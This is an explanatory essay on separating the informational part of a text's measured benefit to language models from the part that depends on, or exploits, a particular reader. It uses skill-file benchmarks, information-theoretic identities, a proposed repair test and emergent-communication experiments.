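# How much of a text's measured benefit is information, and how much depends on one particular reader

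## What a text's measured gain is and what it mixes together

The measured gain of a text is how much better a reader does at a task with the text than without it. Researchers measure it for many kinds of text that support the work of language models, including hints, prompts, explanations, passages from a search system and instruction files. The writer is the model or person that produces the text, and the reader is the model or person that uses it to do the task. When the reader is a model, "reader" means a fixed configuration of the model and its harness, the software that gives it files and runs its commands.

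Developers often give a model extra know-how through a *skill*, a folder that holds a file of plain-language instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. *WikiSkill* (Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes skills automatically. In each round, a model attempts a set of training tasks, one agent sorts its failures and successes into lasting notes, and another agent uses the notes to propose a single change to the skill. The system keeps the change only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. One benchmark used to test the system was SpreadsheetBench, a collection of real requests for help with Excel workbooks. On 280 test tasks, the model Qwen-3.6-27B scored 40.8% with no skill and 81.7% with the skill developed from its own attempts, on average over three runs of the whole procedure. In this example, the writer is the skill-writing system,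 the reader is Qwen-3.6-27B, and the gain is 40.9 percentage points.

For any text *t* and reader *r*:

gain(*t*, *r*) = score of *r* with *t* − score of *r* without *t*

In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) define the usefulness of a retrieved passage by the same subtraction. They point out that a passage can help only if the model lacks the knowledge, the passage is relevant to the question, and the model can use its contents. Two of these conditions concern the model, so the gain depends on the reader as well as the text. Given passages that human annotators had marked as good evidence, Llama 3.1-8B rose from 36.2% to 70.5% on a set of real Google queries, while Qwen3-8B rose from 24.7% to 67.3%, a larger gain despite a lower final score.

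The measured gain also depends on the scoring rule. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of how reliably agents work from skills, gains ran from 5.1% to 7.4% across models under loose scoring and from 5.8% to 19.2% under strict scoring. The gain depends, too, on what the model is given in the baseline run. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested expert-curated skills on 87 tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in one harness, Claude Code, and 11.1 in another, OpenHands. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) later audited the benchmark's code and records and found that OpenHands lists 48 skills of its own to the model. That list also appeared in four of the six no-skill runs for which opening prompts were available, so the OpenHands baseline was not free of skills. However, three pairs of models were too few to show whether the extra list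 explains the smaller gains.

### Four origins of a ten-point gain

Suppose a reader solves 40 of 100 tasks alone and 50 with an instruction file. The simplest explanation is that the file contains a fact the reader lacked. One SkillsBench task is to find a distance on an earthquake map, and an answer passes only if it is within 0.01 km of a reference value. The task description requires a map projection but doesn't specify which one. The instruction file, called a skill, does. Zhang and Long computed the distance for the same earthquake in three ways. The projection in the skill gave 3,878.27 km and passed. The great-circle distance, 3,552.98 km, failed, as did a figure from another common projection. Any competent reader could use this fact, but it is partly a fact about the test, because the great-circle distance is also a reasonable answer.

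The ten points could also come from a reminder about the form of the output. In a protein-analysis task, the grading program reads only the computed values stored in a workbook. Zhang and Long gave it two workbooks with the same formulas in all 143 formula cells. The version without stored values passed three of six tests, and the version with them passed all six. A skill that includes an instruction to recalculate before saving can therefore turn a failure into a pass without changing the analysis.

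Some advice helps one model but hinders another. Tang and colleagues' system developed a spreadsheet skill with the small model Qwen-3.5-4B. The skill contained workarounds, such as single-line Python commands, that helped that model avoid execution errors but held back Gemini-3.5-Flash, a stronger model that does better with complete scripts.

The file may also have had no effect. If each task independently has a 40% chance of success, a second run of the same reader under the same conditions will beat the first by ten or more tasks about one time in twelve. Results for single tasks are noisier still. Zhang and Long calculated that with three trials per condition and 18 combinations of model and harness, the average gain on one task has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of nearly ten points. A writer who tries many files and keeps the top scorer adds selection noise,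 the apparent gain from keeping the luckiest measurement.

Real gains combine these origins, and the total does not show how much each contributed. Zhang and Long's reanalysis shows that skills clearly help in SkillsBench, with a statistically significant gain on 30 of 83 tasks and a significant loss on none. But three tasks whose skills supplied requirements missing from the instructions made up 4% of the comparisons and 17% of the summed gain. Leaving them out lowers the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points. This difference does not isolate the effect of the missing requirements, because the same three skills also contain ordinary guidance.

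A text can also cause failures that its net gain doesn't show. *The Regression Tax* (Tank and Nama, 2026) compares runs with and without skills on each task. For GPT-5.4-mini on 94 questions about financial documents, one library of skills fixed 17 failures and broke 15 successes, while another fixed 11 and broke 9, so both had a net gain of two questions. Tank and Nama ran each condition once, so an unknown part of all four counts is due to chance. In 13 of their 18 comparisons, the confidence interval for the net gain includes zero.

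### Why the mixture matters

A developer who will only ever use one reader on one kind of task often doesn't need to separate the parts of the gain, provided the gain is not luck. The mixture becomes a problem when people use the gain to measure the quality of the text.

One such use is training. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a writer model to maintain a library of skills for a reader model whose weights stay fixed. It used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more likely. The reward combined the reader's success on later, related tasks with terms for valid edits, brevity and content quality. If an edit that conveys a fact and an edit that merely suits the reader's habits help it solve the same number of tasks, the success term rewards them equally. The trained writer also helped models that had played no part in its training, including Gemini-2.5-Pro.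 But *EASE* (Xiong and Tan, 2026) trained separate skill writers with different readers, tested every pairing, and found that each writer worked best with the reader from its own training. Together, the two results suggest that such training produces some benefit that carries over to other readers and some that depends on the reader used in training.

A measured gain is also used as evidence that a text is good. Li and colleagues report that curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and they stress that a skill is a set of files that can be moved between models. Across their 18 configurations, the gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points. Teams will give the same files to models outside that list, and people will read and edit them. Those people can use the name of a map projection, but they have little use for a rule that keeps a small model's Python commands to one line.

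### Measuring information in bits

Pass rates are too coarse to show how much a text has conveyed. Suppose a reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.50, and a text raises the right answer to 0.45 while the wrong one stays at 0.50. The reader still picks the wrong answer, so accuracy does not improve even though the text helped. Information theory provides a finer score and three related quantities.

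**Log loss** is the penalty for the probability *q* that a reader gave to the answer that turned out to be correct:

log loss = −log₂ *q*

With base-2 logarithms, log loss is measured in bits. Giving the right answer a probability of 1/2 produces a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 produces 2 bits and 1/8 produces 3. The loss is zero when the reader is certain of the right answer and infinite when it gives that answer a probability of zero. The gain in log loss is the loss without the text minus the loss with it. In the example above, the loss falls from 1.74 to 1.15 bits, a gain of 0.58 bits. A reader minimises its expected log loss by reporting its actual probabilities.

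**Entropy** is the lowest average log loss that anyone can reach who knows how often each answer occurs and nothing more. For an answer *Y* with probabilities *p*(*y*):

H(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Suppose a task depends on which of four columns, A to D, a user has in mind. If all four are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If A is right half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each, the entropy is 1.75 bits, because the answer is easier to guess.

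**Mutual information** is the average drop in entropy that comes from seeing the text *T*:

I(*Y*; *T*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *T*)

The last term is the entropy that remains once the text is known, averaged over the texts that might have appeared. In the example of four equally likely columns, if the text says either "A or B" or "C or D", whichever is true, one of the two bits of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Mutual information is never negative. It depends only on the joint distribution of texts and answers, not on any reader. The text must vary with the facts to carry information about them, so a writer who produces the same sentence whichever column is right conveys zero bits about the column, however sensible the sentence is.

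**Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL, is the extra average loss from believing the wrong distribution. If the answers follow *p* and the reader believes *q*:

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ [*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)]

The reader's expected log loss is the entropy of *p* plus this divergence. For example, a reader might see "A or B", with the two columns equally likely, but favour the first column out of habit and give A a probability of 7/8 and B 1/8. Its average loss is 1.60 bits, and the lowest attainable is 1 bit, so the KL divergence is 0.60 bits. A reader who ignores the text and leaves 1/4 on each of the four columns has an average loss of 2 bits, for a KL divergence of 1 bit. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it depends on their order, so exchanging *p* and *q* in the 7/8 example gives 0.46 bits.

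### Transfer and the transferable share

Transfer is the appearance of a gain in a reader on which nobody selected or optimised the text. The transferable share expresses its size relative to the gain on the original reader:

transferable share = average gain of the other readers ÷ gain of the original reader

If a file adds 10 points for the original reader and 6 and 2 points for two others, the others gain 4 points on average, so the share is 4/10, or 40%. The figure means little without a list of the other readers. It can exceed 100% if the others gain more on average than the original reader, or fall below zero if the text lowers their average score.

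The transferable share has to be computed from gains, because a ratio of two readers' scores can point the opposite way. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested weaker models on 150 questions about data tables, using unchanged public data-analysis skills that already helped a strong model, GPT-5.4. The skills raised GPT-5.4's score by 4 points, from 82.0% to 86.0%, but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 6, from 74.7% to 68.7%. The transferable share to GPT-4.1-mini is therefore −150%. Dividing GPT-4.1-mini's score with the skills by GPT-5.4's gives 80%, but most of that reflects ability the weaker model had before it saw the text.

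A third model, GPT-5.4-mini, rose from 77.3% to 81.3%, the same 4 points as GPT-5.4, so its share is 100%. Averaging the shares of the two weaker models gives −25%, which is far from either model's own share. The share is also sensitive to small changes in GPT-5.4's gain. Four points on 150 questions is six questions, and if GPT-5.4 had gained on four or eight instead, GPT-4.1-mini's share would have been −225% or about −113%. When the original gain is this small, the separate gains and their margins of error are more informative than the ratio.

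## Two separate distinctions: shared or reader-specific, informing or exploiting

The transferable share measures how much of a gain other readers get, but not how the text produces that gain. If the share is 100%, the text could contain a fact that every reader lacked or a fallacy that fools them all. A lesson that only one reader needed could have a share of zero, and so could a string of characters that triggers a bug in one model.

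These examples differ in two ways. A gain is *shared* if it appears across a stated population of readers, and *reader-specific* if it depends on which of them reads the text. A gain is *informing* if it comes from something useful in the text, such as a fact, a method or a clearer statement of the task. It is *exploiting* if it depends on a defect in the reader and would disappear if someone fixed the defect without changing the text.

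| | Informing | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared** | A fact that every reader lacks, such as the month in which a company's financial year starts | A fallacy that leads every reader to the answer that scores |
| **Reader-specific** | A lesson on a spreadsheet function that only one reader never learned | A string that triggers one model's bug |

The cells describe parts of a gain, and a single instruction file can contain all four.

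Whether a gap in knowledge belongs to one reader or to many can only be found by measuring. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models on facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. For each pair of models, it divided the number of facts neither model knew by the number that at least one didn't know, and it did the same for known facts. Between models from different families, this overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. A note that fills one model's gap on this subject would therefore usually fill a gap in the others too. The overlap in unknown facts is high partly because the models knew so few of the facts.

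Many people misread relative risks, which is a good example of a shared flaw. *Nudge Versus Boost* (Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig, 2015) describes an experiment on two ways of presenting a cancer test. When respondents were told that the test cuts the chance of dying from the cancer by about a third over ten years, 80% said they would probably take it. When they were told that the chance falls from about 3 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000, only 53% did. Both descriptions give the same benefit. If the score is the percentage of people who agree to the test, the first wording scores 27 points higher, largely because of this misreading.

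Some flaws differ between readers. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", although neither character carries any information about the answers. Su and colleagues could put any of the open models they compared in first place by choosing the character. Sensitivity to the separator is common, but the most helpful separator differs between models.

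### Why "information versus idiosyncrasy" is too coarse

A gain can be shared across readers or specific to one, and it can come from informing the reader or from exploiting a flaw in the reader. Together, these distinctions give four cases: a fact that informs many readers, a lesson that only one reader needs, a fallacy that misleads many readers, and a bug specific to one model. Dividing gains into real information and one model's idiosyncrasies leaves out the lesson and the fallacy.

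Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, make a similar distinction between "problem-level patterns" and "model-specific quirks". They gave one model's written reasoning to other models and measured how often the models then agreed. On 100 medical calculations, agreement rose from 25% to 66%, but the models also agreed more often on wrong answers. Agreement therefore shows that an explanation has a shared effect, but showing whether it helps requires a separate measure, such as accuracy.

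A debate about image classifiers similarly conflated the two distinctions. An *adversarial example* is an image altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that such alterations often use patterns that do predict the label, although people cannot make sense of them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with a method for making alterations that work on only one classifier, and called these alterations bugs. They fooled the target classifier 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% and 52.1% for a standard method. In a published response, Ilyas and colleagues took the new alterations' failure to fool other classifiers as further evidence of a link between predictive patterns and alterations that fool more than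 one classifier.

That link may hold for these classifiers, but it cannot serve as a definition, because a flaw shared by all classifiers would also transfer, while a predictive pattern that only one classifier had learned to detect would not.

### Which reader counts as competent?

Another approach is to call a text informing if a competent reader would gain from it. The classification then depends on what "competent" means, and each of four plausible meanings fails in some case.

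An *ideal Bayesian* has unlimited computing power and updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. It gains nothing from a clearer restatement of facts it already has, but people often gain a lot. Suppose 0.3% of people have a certain cancer, a test detects half of the cases, and 0.3% of healthy people also test positive. Most people struggle to work out how likely it is that someone with a positive result has the cancer. The problem is easier with counts. Of 10,000 people, 30 have the cancer and 15 of them test positive. About 30 healthy people also test positive, so the chance is about 15 in 45, or one third. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig report that advanced medical students solved such problems far more often with counts than with probabilities. A standard that counted only what an ideal Bayesian would learn would wrongly exclude this gain in understanding.

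*A reader trained on the writer's messages* can learn any regular code. Suppose a writer ends a hint with a full stop when the answer is A and leaves it out when the answer is B. After enough examples, the trained reader gets the answer every time, while a reader without that training sees only careless punctuation. This standard gives the hint full credit for information that hardly anyone can use. Ilyas and colleagues relied on a test of this type, and Nakkiran repeated it. They trained a new classifier on altered images, each with the label that the alteration was meant to produce, and then tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels. Guessing gives 10%. The new classifier scored 2.5% after training on Nakkiran's alterations. After training on the standard ones it scored 23.7%, so it had learned something true about ordinary photographs from alterations that mean nothing to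 a person.

Defining the reader as *a typical member of a named population* fails when most of that population shares a flaw. Most people in the cancer-test experiment responded to the relative figure, so a typical person "gains" from a misreading. The result also depends on which population is named. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the patterns behind adversarial examples are useful to classifiers trained in one way but much less useful to those trained in other ways.

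Human experts can overlook content that models can extract from a text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled strings from which two small models could reconstruct an ordinary passage. A sentence about a company's share price became a jumble of code, punctuation and German words. Duan and colleagues then gave such strings to other models and asked questions about their contents, which concerned invented entities so that no model could answer from memory. GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions correctly from the garbled strings, 98% from the original passages, and 61% from a control text of shuffled words and added symbols. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) had already found unintelligible prompts that work on more than one model. Experts can also overestimate how useful a text is to a model. On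 two sets of questions, Zhang and colleagues found that only about half of the passages that annotators had marked as good evidence helped a given model. Some of the others didn't help because the model could already answer without them.

A named population is still the right standard for deciding whether a gain is shared, because the question is who gains. Whether a text exploits a reader depends on how that reader gained, so a test for exploitation has to change the reader.

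### The repair test

The test follows from the definition of exploitation. Name a defect, repair it, leave the text alone and measure the gain again. If *r*′ is the reader *r* after the repair, then:

part due to the defect = gain(*t*, *r*) − gain(*t*, *r*′)

The repair must not teach the reader what the text says, because that would also remove the gain, and every informing text would then count as exploiting.

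Research on public policy already makes a similar distinction. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig define a *nudge* as a way of steering people that exploits a cognitive shortcoming, and a *boost* as a way of improving their competence. In *Nudge Versus Boost* (2019), Hertwig and Ryall model a policymaker who can permanently remove the bias a nudge depends on, after which the nudge no longer works. In their model, a policymaker who expects to disagree with people in future may leave the bias in place to keep the nudge available, even when removing the bias would be best for everyone now.

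The size of an effect does not show whether it is informing or exploiting. When one pension plan enrolled employees at a contribution rate of 3% unless they chose another, 28% of them ended up at that rate. When the default was 6%, 49% ended up at 6%. Some researchers attribute such effects to inertia, which would make the default exploiting. Others think that people treat a default as a recommendation, which would make it informing. Curing employees of inertia could separate the two explanations, because they would then stop following the default unless they were treating it as a recommendation.

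Training image classifiers on altered images makes them more resistant to alteration. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) found that classifiers trained this way strongly resist alterations that use only bugs. They still fail when an alteration is strong enough to change the features that predict the label.

Comparing gains alone doesn't show why a repair removed a gain. Suppose a reader solves 40 of 100 tasks without a file and 50 with it, and a repair to the reader reduces the gain to zero. If the repaired reader solves 40 tasks with or without the file, the file worked only by triggering the defect. If it solves 50 either way, the file had been compensating for the defect. Both results meet the definition of exploitation, but in the second case the file gave the unrepaired reader real help. "Exploiting" therefore describes how a gain arises and does not imply that the text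 is harmful or the writer dishonest.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a hint in Welsh helps the only Welsh reader in a panel. The gain is reader-specific, but the hint informs, because knowing Welsh is not a defect to repair. Garbled strings are harder to classify. Duan and colleagues found that models read them by filtering out irrelevant words and inferring a meaning from the rest. A developer could remove the gain by training a model to ignore garbled input, but the model might also lose its ability to read a message full of typing errors. Removing a useful skill like this should not count as a repair.

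A bare answer, such as "The answer is B", helps any reader that can copy it. Repairing a reader's flaws other than gullibility leaves the gain in place, so the text is shared and informing. It may teach nothing that helps with the next task, but that is a question about which tasks benefit. Researchers who want to study explanations can have another model delete any explicit answers from the reasoning, as Pal and colleagues did. Repairing gullibility might remove the gain, because a careful reader doesn't copy every answer it sees. It copies only when the writer is more likely to be right than the reader is alone. If the writer is reliable, the careful reader still copies the answer and the gain remains.

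The instruction "Work step by step" is the same for every task, so it conveys zero bits about any answer. It can still raise a model's score by getting the model to write out its reasoning, and a model that does so by default has less to gain from it. The instruction exploits a defect only if answering immediately counts as one.

Repeating a question raises the same problem, and here there is evidence of what a repair does. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven models the whole prompt twice. These models process text from left to right, so they cannot take later words into account when processing earlier ones. By the time they process the second copy, they have already seen the whole prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. With reasoning off, repetition significantly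 improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worsened them in none. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help. When the models were asked to think step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons and hurt in one. The researchers note that reasoning often begins by restating parts of the prompt, so it can act as a repair. If left-to-right processing is a defect, most of the gain from repetition came from exploiting that defect.

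In the protein-analysis task, the instruction to recalculate before saving works around a limit of the grading program rather than the reader. It would still be needed if the reader's defects were repaired, so it counts as informing. Now suppose that the harness cuts off long outputs and the file advises printing 50 lines at a time. The reader includes the harness, so repairing the harness removes the gain. If the cut-off is a defect, the advice counts as exploiting, although an engineer would call it useful. Whether advice counts as informing or exploiting therefore depends on what the reader includes and which of its limits count as defects.

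Suppose a reader accepts a valid argument only because it sounds confident, and would accept an invalid one in the same tone. After a repair that removes this weakness, the reader might follow the reasoning and still accept the argument. The gain survives, so the test finds no exploitation, even though only the tone persuaded the reader the first time. To detect the exploitation, an experimenter also has to change the text, for example by keeping the tone and breaking the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a related view, held by Massimo Renzo, that manipulation can include getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

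### Does "defect" smuggle in a standard?

A reader that knew everything and never made a mistake would gain nothing from any text, so every gain makes up for some shortcoming in the reader. Calling it ignorance when a reader doesn't know a spreadsheet function, but a defect when the reader is swayed by punctuation, seems to assume the conclusion.

Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge Versus Boost: A Distinction Without a Normative Difference*, make a similar objection to the policy research. They argue that nudges and boosts can't be separated, without circularity, in a way that shows which policies are permissible. An experimenter can't simply appeal to rationality either, because there are many notions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, such as objective, subjective and ecological reason, and treats the choice among them as an open problem for theories that define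 manipulation as interference with reason.

The objection is correct that "defect" depends on a standard, and the best reply is to state the standard before measuring anything. For a file of spreadsheet instructions, the standard might exclude unfamiliarity with the workbook or the software as a defect, but include changes in the reader's answers caused by the separator between examples, the order of the options or the tone of an argument. It should also define what counts as part of the reader and what a repair may change.

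Naming the standard in advance prevents a researcher from choosing the label after seeing the result, but someone could still write a standard to suit a favourite text. A further safeguard is to count only defects that show up without that text. The separator effect passes this check because anyone can measure it on ordinary exam questions. If the only sign of a defect is that the reader gains from the text being tested, it fails the check, and calling that gain exploiting would be circular.

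Sims and Müller's objection is also weaker here than in public policy, because the repair test does not determine whether anyone may use a text. Its result always depends on the chosen standard. Two researchers might disagree about whether left-to-right processing is a defect, and so about whether repeating a question exploits it. They could still agree on all four scores, measured with and without the repetition, before and after the repair.

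## An exact split of the gain for an ideal interpreter

The repair test compares four scores, none of which measures how much information the text contains. Log loss makes that measurement possible because, when it is the score, a text's average gain equals the information in the text plus the amount by which the text reduces the reader's own error.

Let *X* be the question, *Y* the right answer and *T* the text. The true distribution, *p*, gives the frequency of each combination of question, text and answer. The reader's beliefs, *q*, are the probabilities it assigns to the answers, first from the question alone and then from the question and the text. An *ideal interpreter* is a reader whose beliefs match *p* both times.

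The derivation starts by writing the loss without the text as two logarithms:

−log₂ *q*(*Y* | *X*) = −log₂ *p*(*Y* | *X*) + log₂ [*p*(*Y* | *X*) / *q*(*Y* | *X*)]

The next step is to average over all questions and answers, which the symbol E denotes. The first part becomes the entropy that remains once the question is known. The second becomes the KL divergence between the true distribution and the reader's beliefs:

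loss without the text = H(*Y* | *X*) + E D(*p*(*Y* | *X*) ‖ *q*(*Y* | *X*))

The same steps give the loss with the text:

loss with the text = H(*Y* | *X*, *T*) + E D(*p*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) ‖ *q*(*Y* | *X*, *T*))

The gain is the first loss minus the second. The difference between the two entropies is the *conditional mutual information*, I(*Y*; *T* | *X*), which is the average drop in uncertainty that the text brings to someone who has already seen the question. Therefore:

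gain = I(*Y*; *T* | *X*) + E D(*p*(*Y* | *X*) ‖ *q*(*Y* | *X*)) − E D(*p*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) ‖ *q*(*Y* | *X*, *T*))

The gain equals the information, plus the reader's error before reading, minus its error after reading. This identity is exact as long as both losses are finite, so the reader must never give zero probability to an answer that can occur. An ideal interpreter makes no error at either stage and gains exactly the information. A real reader can gain more if the text also corrects a mistaken belief, or less if it misreads the text.

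Similar splits exist for other scores. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) separates the expected score into an entropy and a divergence for any strictly proper score, such as squared error. A score is strictly proper if it is best on average only when the forecast matches the true probabilities. Bröcker compares a forecast with how often each outcome follows that forecast, while the identity compares it with the probabilities that the question and text imply. The reader who ignores "A or B" and leaves 1/4 on each of the four equally likely columns is therefore perfectly reliable in Bröcker's sense, but still has one bit of error after reading under the identity.

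*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a further reason to prefer log loss. It measures the benefit of a piece of evidence by how far the evidence lowers the best attainable loss. It then requires that merging two answers into one not raise this benefit if the evidence never changes their relative odds. With three or more possible answers, only mutual information, which is the benefit under log loss, meets this requirement, apart from the choice of units. With two, other measures also qualify, including the one based on squared error. For someone who already has the question, the mutual information is I(*Y*; *T* | *X*).

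### "The coin is fair"

Suppose a reader believes that a fair coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads. Its loss is 0.15 bits when the coin lands heads and 3.32 bits when it lands tails, an average of 1.737 bits. The reader then sees the text "The coin is fair", believes it and changes its estimate to 0.5. Its loss is now 1 bit either way, a gain of 0.737 bits.

The text carries no information about the toss, which is as uncertain as before. The whole gain comes from correcting the reader's error, which falls from 0.737 bits to zero. A calibrated reader, who gave heads a probability of 0.5 from the start, gains nothing.

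The identity applies to average gains. On a single toss, the first reader's gain from the text is −0.85 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails.

Whether the sentence "The coin is fair" carries information depends on what else the writer might have written. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of fair coins and coins that land heads 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin, and the writer truthfully reports which kind it is. The overall chance of heads is 0.7, and the text now carries 0.147 bits of information about the toss. The same reader, who expects a 0.9 chance of heads from every coin, still gains 0.737 bits when the coin is fair and nothing when it is biased, for an average of 0.368. The identity splits this average into 0.147 bits of information and 0.222 bits from correcting the reader's error.

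For instruction files, the size of the information term depends heavily on the choice of cases. The file for the earthquake task names the map projection that the test expects. On that benchmark the file and the projection never vary, so an ideal interpreter already knows the projection and gains nothing from the file. The information term becomes positive only if *p* covers many possible benchmarks with different conventions, each with a matching file. The same problem arises with a passage that answers a trivia question. If every question has one right answer, a reader whose beliefs match *p* already knows all the answers and learns nothing from any passage. To credit the passage with information, a researcher has to define *p* so that the answer is uncertain, and the number of bits depends on that definition.

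### The information cancels between readers

The information term contains *p* but not *q*, so it is the same for every reader of the same texts on the same questions. When a researcher subtracts one reader's gain from another's, it disappears:

gain of reader 1 − gain of reader 2 = (error before − error after, for reader 1) − (error before − error after, for reader 2)

For example, suppose again that four columns are equally likely and the text truthfully says either "A or B" or "C or D". Reader 1 starts with a probability of 5/8 on column A and 1/8 on each of the others, but interprets the text perfectly. Reader 2 starts with 1/4 on each column, but after reading puts 7/8 on whichever column the text names first.

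| | Information | Error before | Error after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 1.42 |
| Reader 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.60 | 1.02 |

The readers' gains differ by 1.02 bits, entirely because of their errors. If those errors stayed the same, the gains would differ by the same amount whether the text carried half a bit or three bits. Comparing two readers therefore cannot measure the information in a text, even when the scores are exact.

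Readers can also gain equally from a text that gives them no information about the outcome. Two readers who both expect heads with probability 0.9 each gain 0.737 bits from "The coin is fair", and none of that gain is information about the toss. Their gain is entirely shared, so the information term is not the same as the shared component.

### Estimating the split with a fresh listener

Outside invented examples, nobody knows *p*, so researchers have to estimate the terms. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent Communication* for a signalling game between two small neural networks. One network, the speaker, receives an object and sends a message made of arbitrary symbols. The other, the listener, tries to reconstruct the object from the message. The symbols mean nothing at first, and the networks develop a language by learning from the results.

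With *Y* for the object and *T* for the message, Rita and colleagues split the loss that the two networks share:

loss = H(*Y* | *T*) + E D(*p*(*Y* | *T*) ‖ *q*(*Y* | *T*))

Rita and colleagues call the first term the *information loss*, which is zero when every message refers to a single object. The second is the *co-adaptation loss*, the gap between the listener and the best possible listener for that speaker. These are the two parts of the loss with the text in the derivation above, for a game with no separate question. In an appendix, they extend the formula to listeners who also see something besides the message, which can serve as the question.

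The best possible listener is hard to calculate because the objects had six attributes with ten values each, which makes a million combinations. Rita and colleagues approximated it with a *probe* listener. They froze the speaker and the original listener, then trained a new listener with random initial weights on the speaker's messages until it stopped improving. The probe's loss estimates the information loss, and the original listener's extra loss estimates the co-adaptation loss. If the probe can't master the language, its failure inflates the estimated information loss.

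The networks trained on 4,000 objects. The information loss soon fell to almost zero on both those objects and new ones, so the speaker's messages were unambiguous. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The listener was overfitting, meaning that it learned details of the training objects that did not hold for others.

Rita and colleagues then compared three ways of training the listener:

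- A *continuous* listener learns alongside the speaker throughout, as was standard in the field.
- A *partial* listener starts again from random weights after every update to the speaker and trains for a fixed number of steps.
- An *early-stopping* listener also starts again each time, but trains only until its performance on a separate set of objects stops improving.

To test the resulting languages, they trained another new listener on each one and measured what share of the attributes of unseen objects it reconstructed correctly. It scored 58% on languages that developed with a continuous listener, and 95% on those that developed with an early-stopping listener or the best partial one. The co-adaptation loss on new objects fell from 4.64 to about 1. The languages also became more orderly, as the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ rose from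 0.22 to about 0.4.

Too little training was also harmful. Partial listeners that trained for fewer than 50 steps did poorly on all objects, and those that trained for more than 250 did well on the training objects but poorly on new ones. Adapting to the listener helped the speaker, since the score on unseen objects fell by 15 points when Rita and colleagues removed the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's objective. Early stopping also helped on photographs. With 1% of the usual training images, it raised accuracy from 39% to 69% on celebrity faces and from 51% to 64% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In these games, however, better generalisation did not go with more orderly languages.

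These results come from small networks from 2022 that had to invent a language, so the numbers are a poor guide to how today's language models use English. The formula and the probe are the more lasting contributions. Their main limitation is that every probe trains on the speaker's own messages. A low co-adaptation loss means that a listener understands its speaker, and a low information loss means that a new listener could learn to. Neither loss measures what a new listener would understand before training on that speaker's messages, which later experiments have tested.

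### A private code counts as full information

Relabelling the messages one for one leaves mutual information unchanged, a well-known property that Jiao and colleagues mention. Rita and colleagues' main experiments used a vocabulary of ten symbols, whose meanings can be shuffled in more than 3.6 million ways. Every shuffled version of a language has the same information term, but a listener trained on one version would misunderstand most of the others.

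A hint that always names the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question carries one full bit of information, because an ideal interpreter reverses it. Suppose a trusting reader starts with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, which is 1 bit of error. After the hint, it gives the named answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1. Its error rises to 3.32 bits, so its gain is 1 − 3.32, or −2.32 bits.

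*Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026) measured how well networks understand partners from other groups. Kim trained 16 separate groups to communicate about images through line drawings, and the receiver chose among ten candidates. On handwritten digits, training continued until receivers were right 95% of the time within their own group. At that accuracy, the drawings must carry at least 2.9 of the 3.3 bits needed to pick one image from ten. When each group was a single agent that interpreted its own drawings, receivers from other groups were right only 22.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With 256 agents in each group, they were right 89.8% of the time. The share of the gain over guessing that transferred to other groups therefore rose from 15% to 94%, although accuracy within groups was the same. On small colour photographs, where training stopped at 60% accuracy, this share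 rose from 11% with single agents to 72% with groups of 64.

Kim found that larger groups produced drawings that looked more like the images, and that strangers better understood agents whose drawings resembled the images more closely. Arbitrary symbols cannot resemble the images, so agents that use them cannot reach a common language this way.

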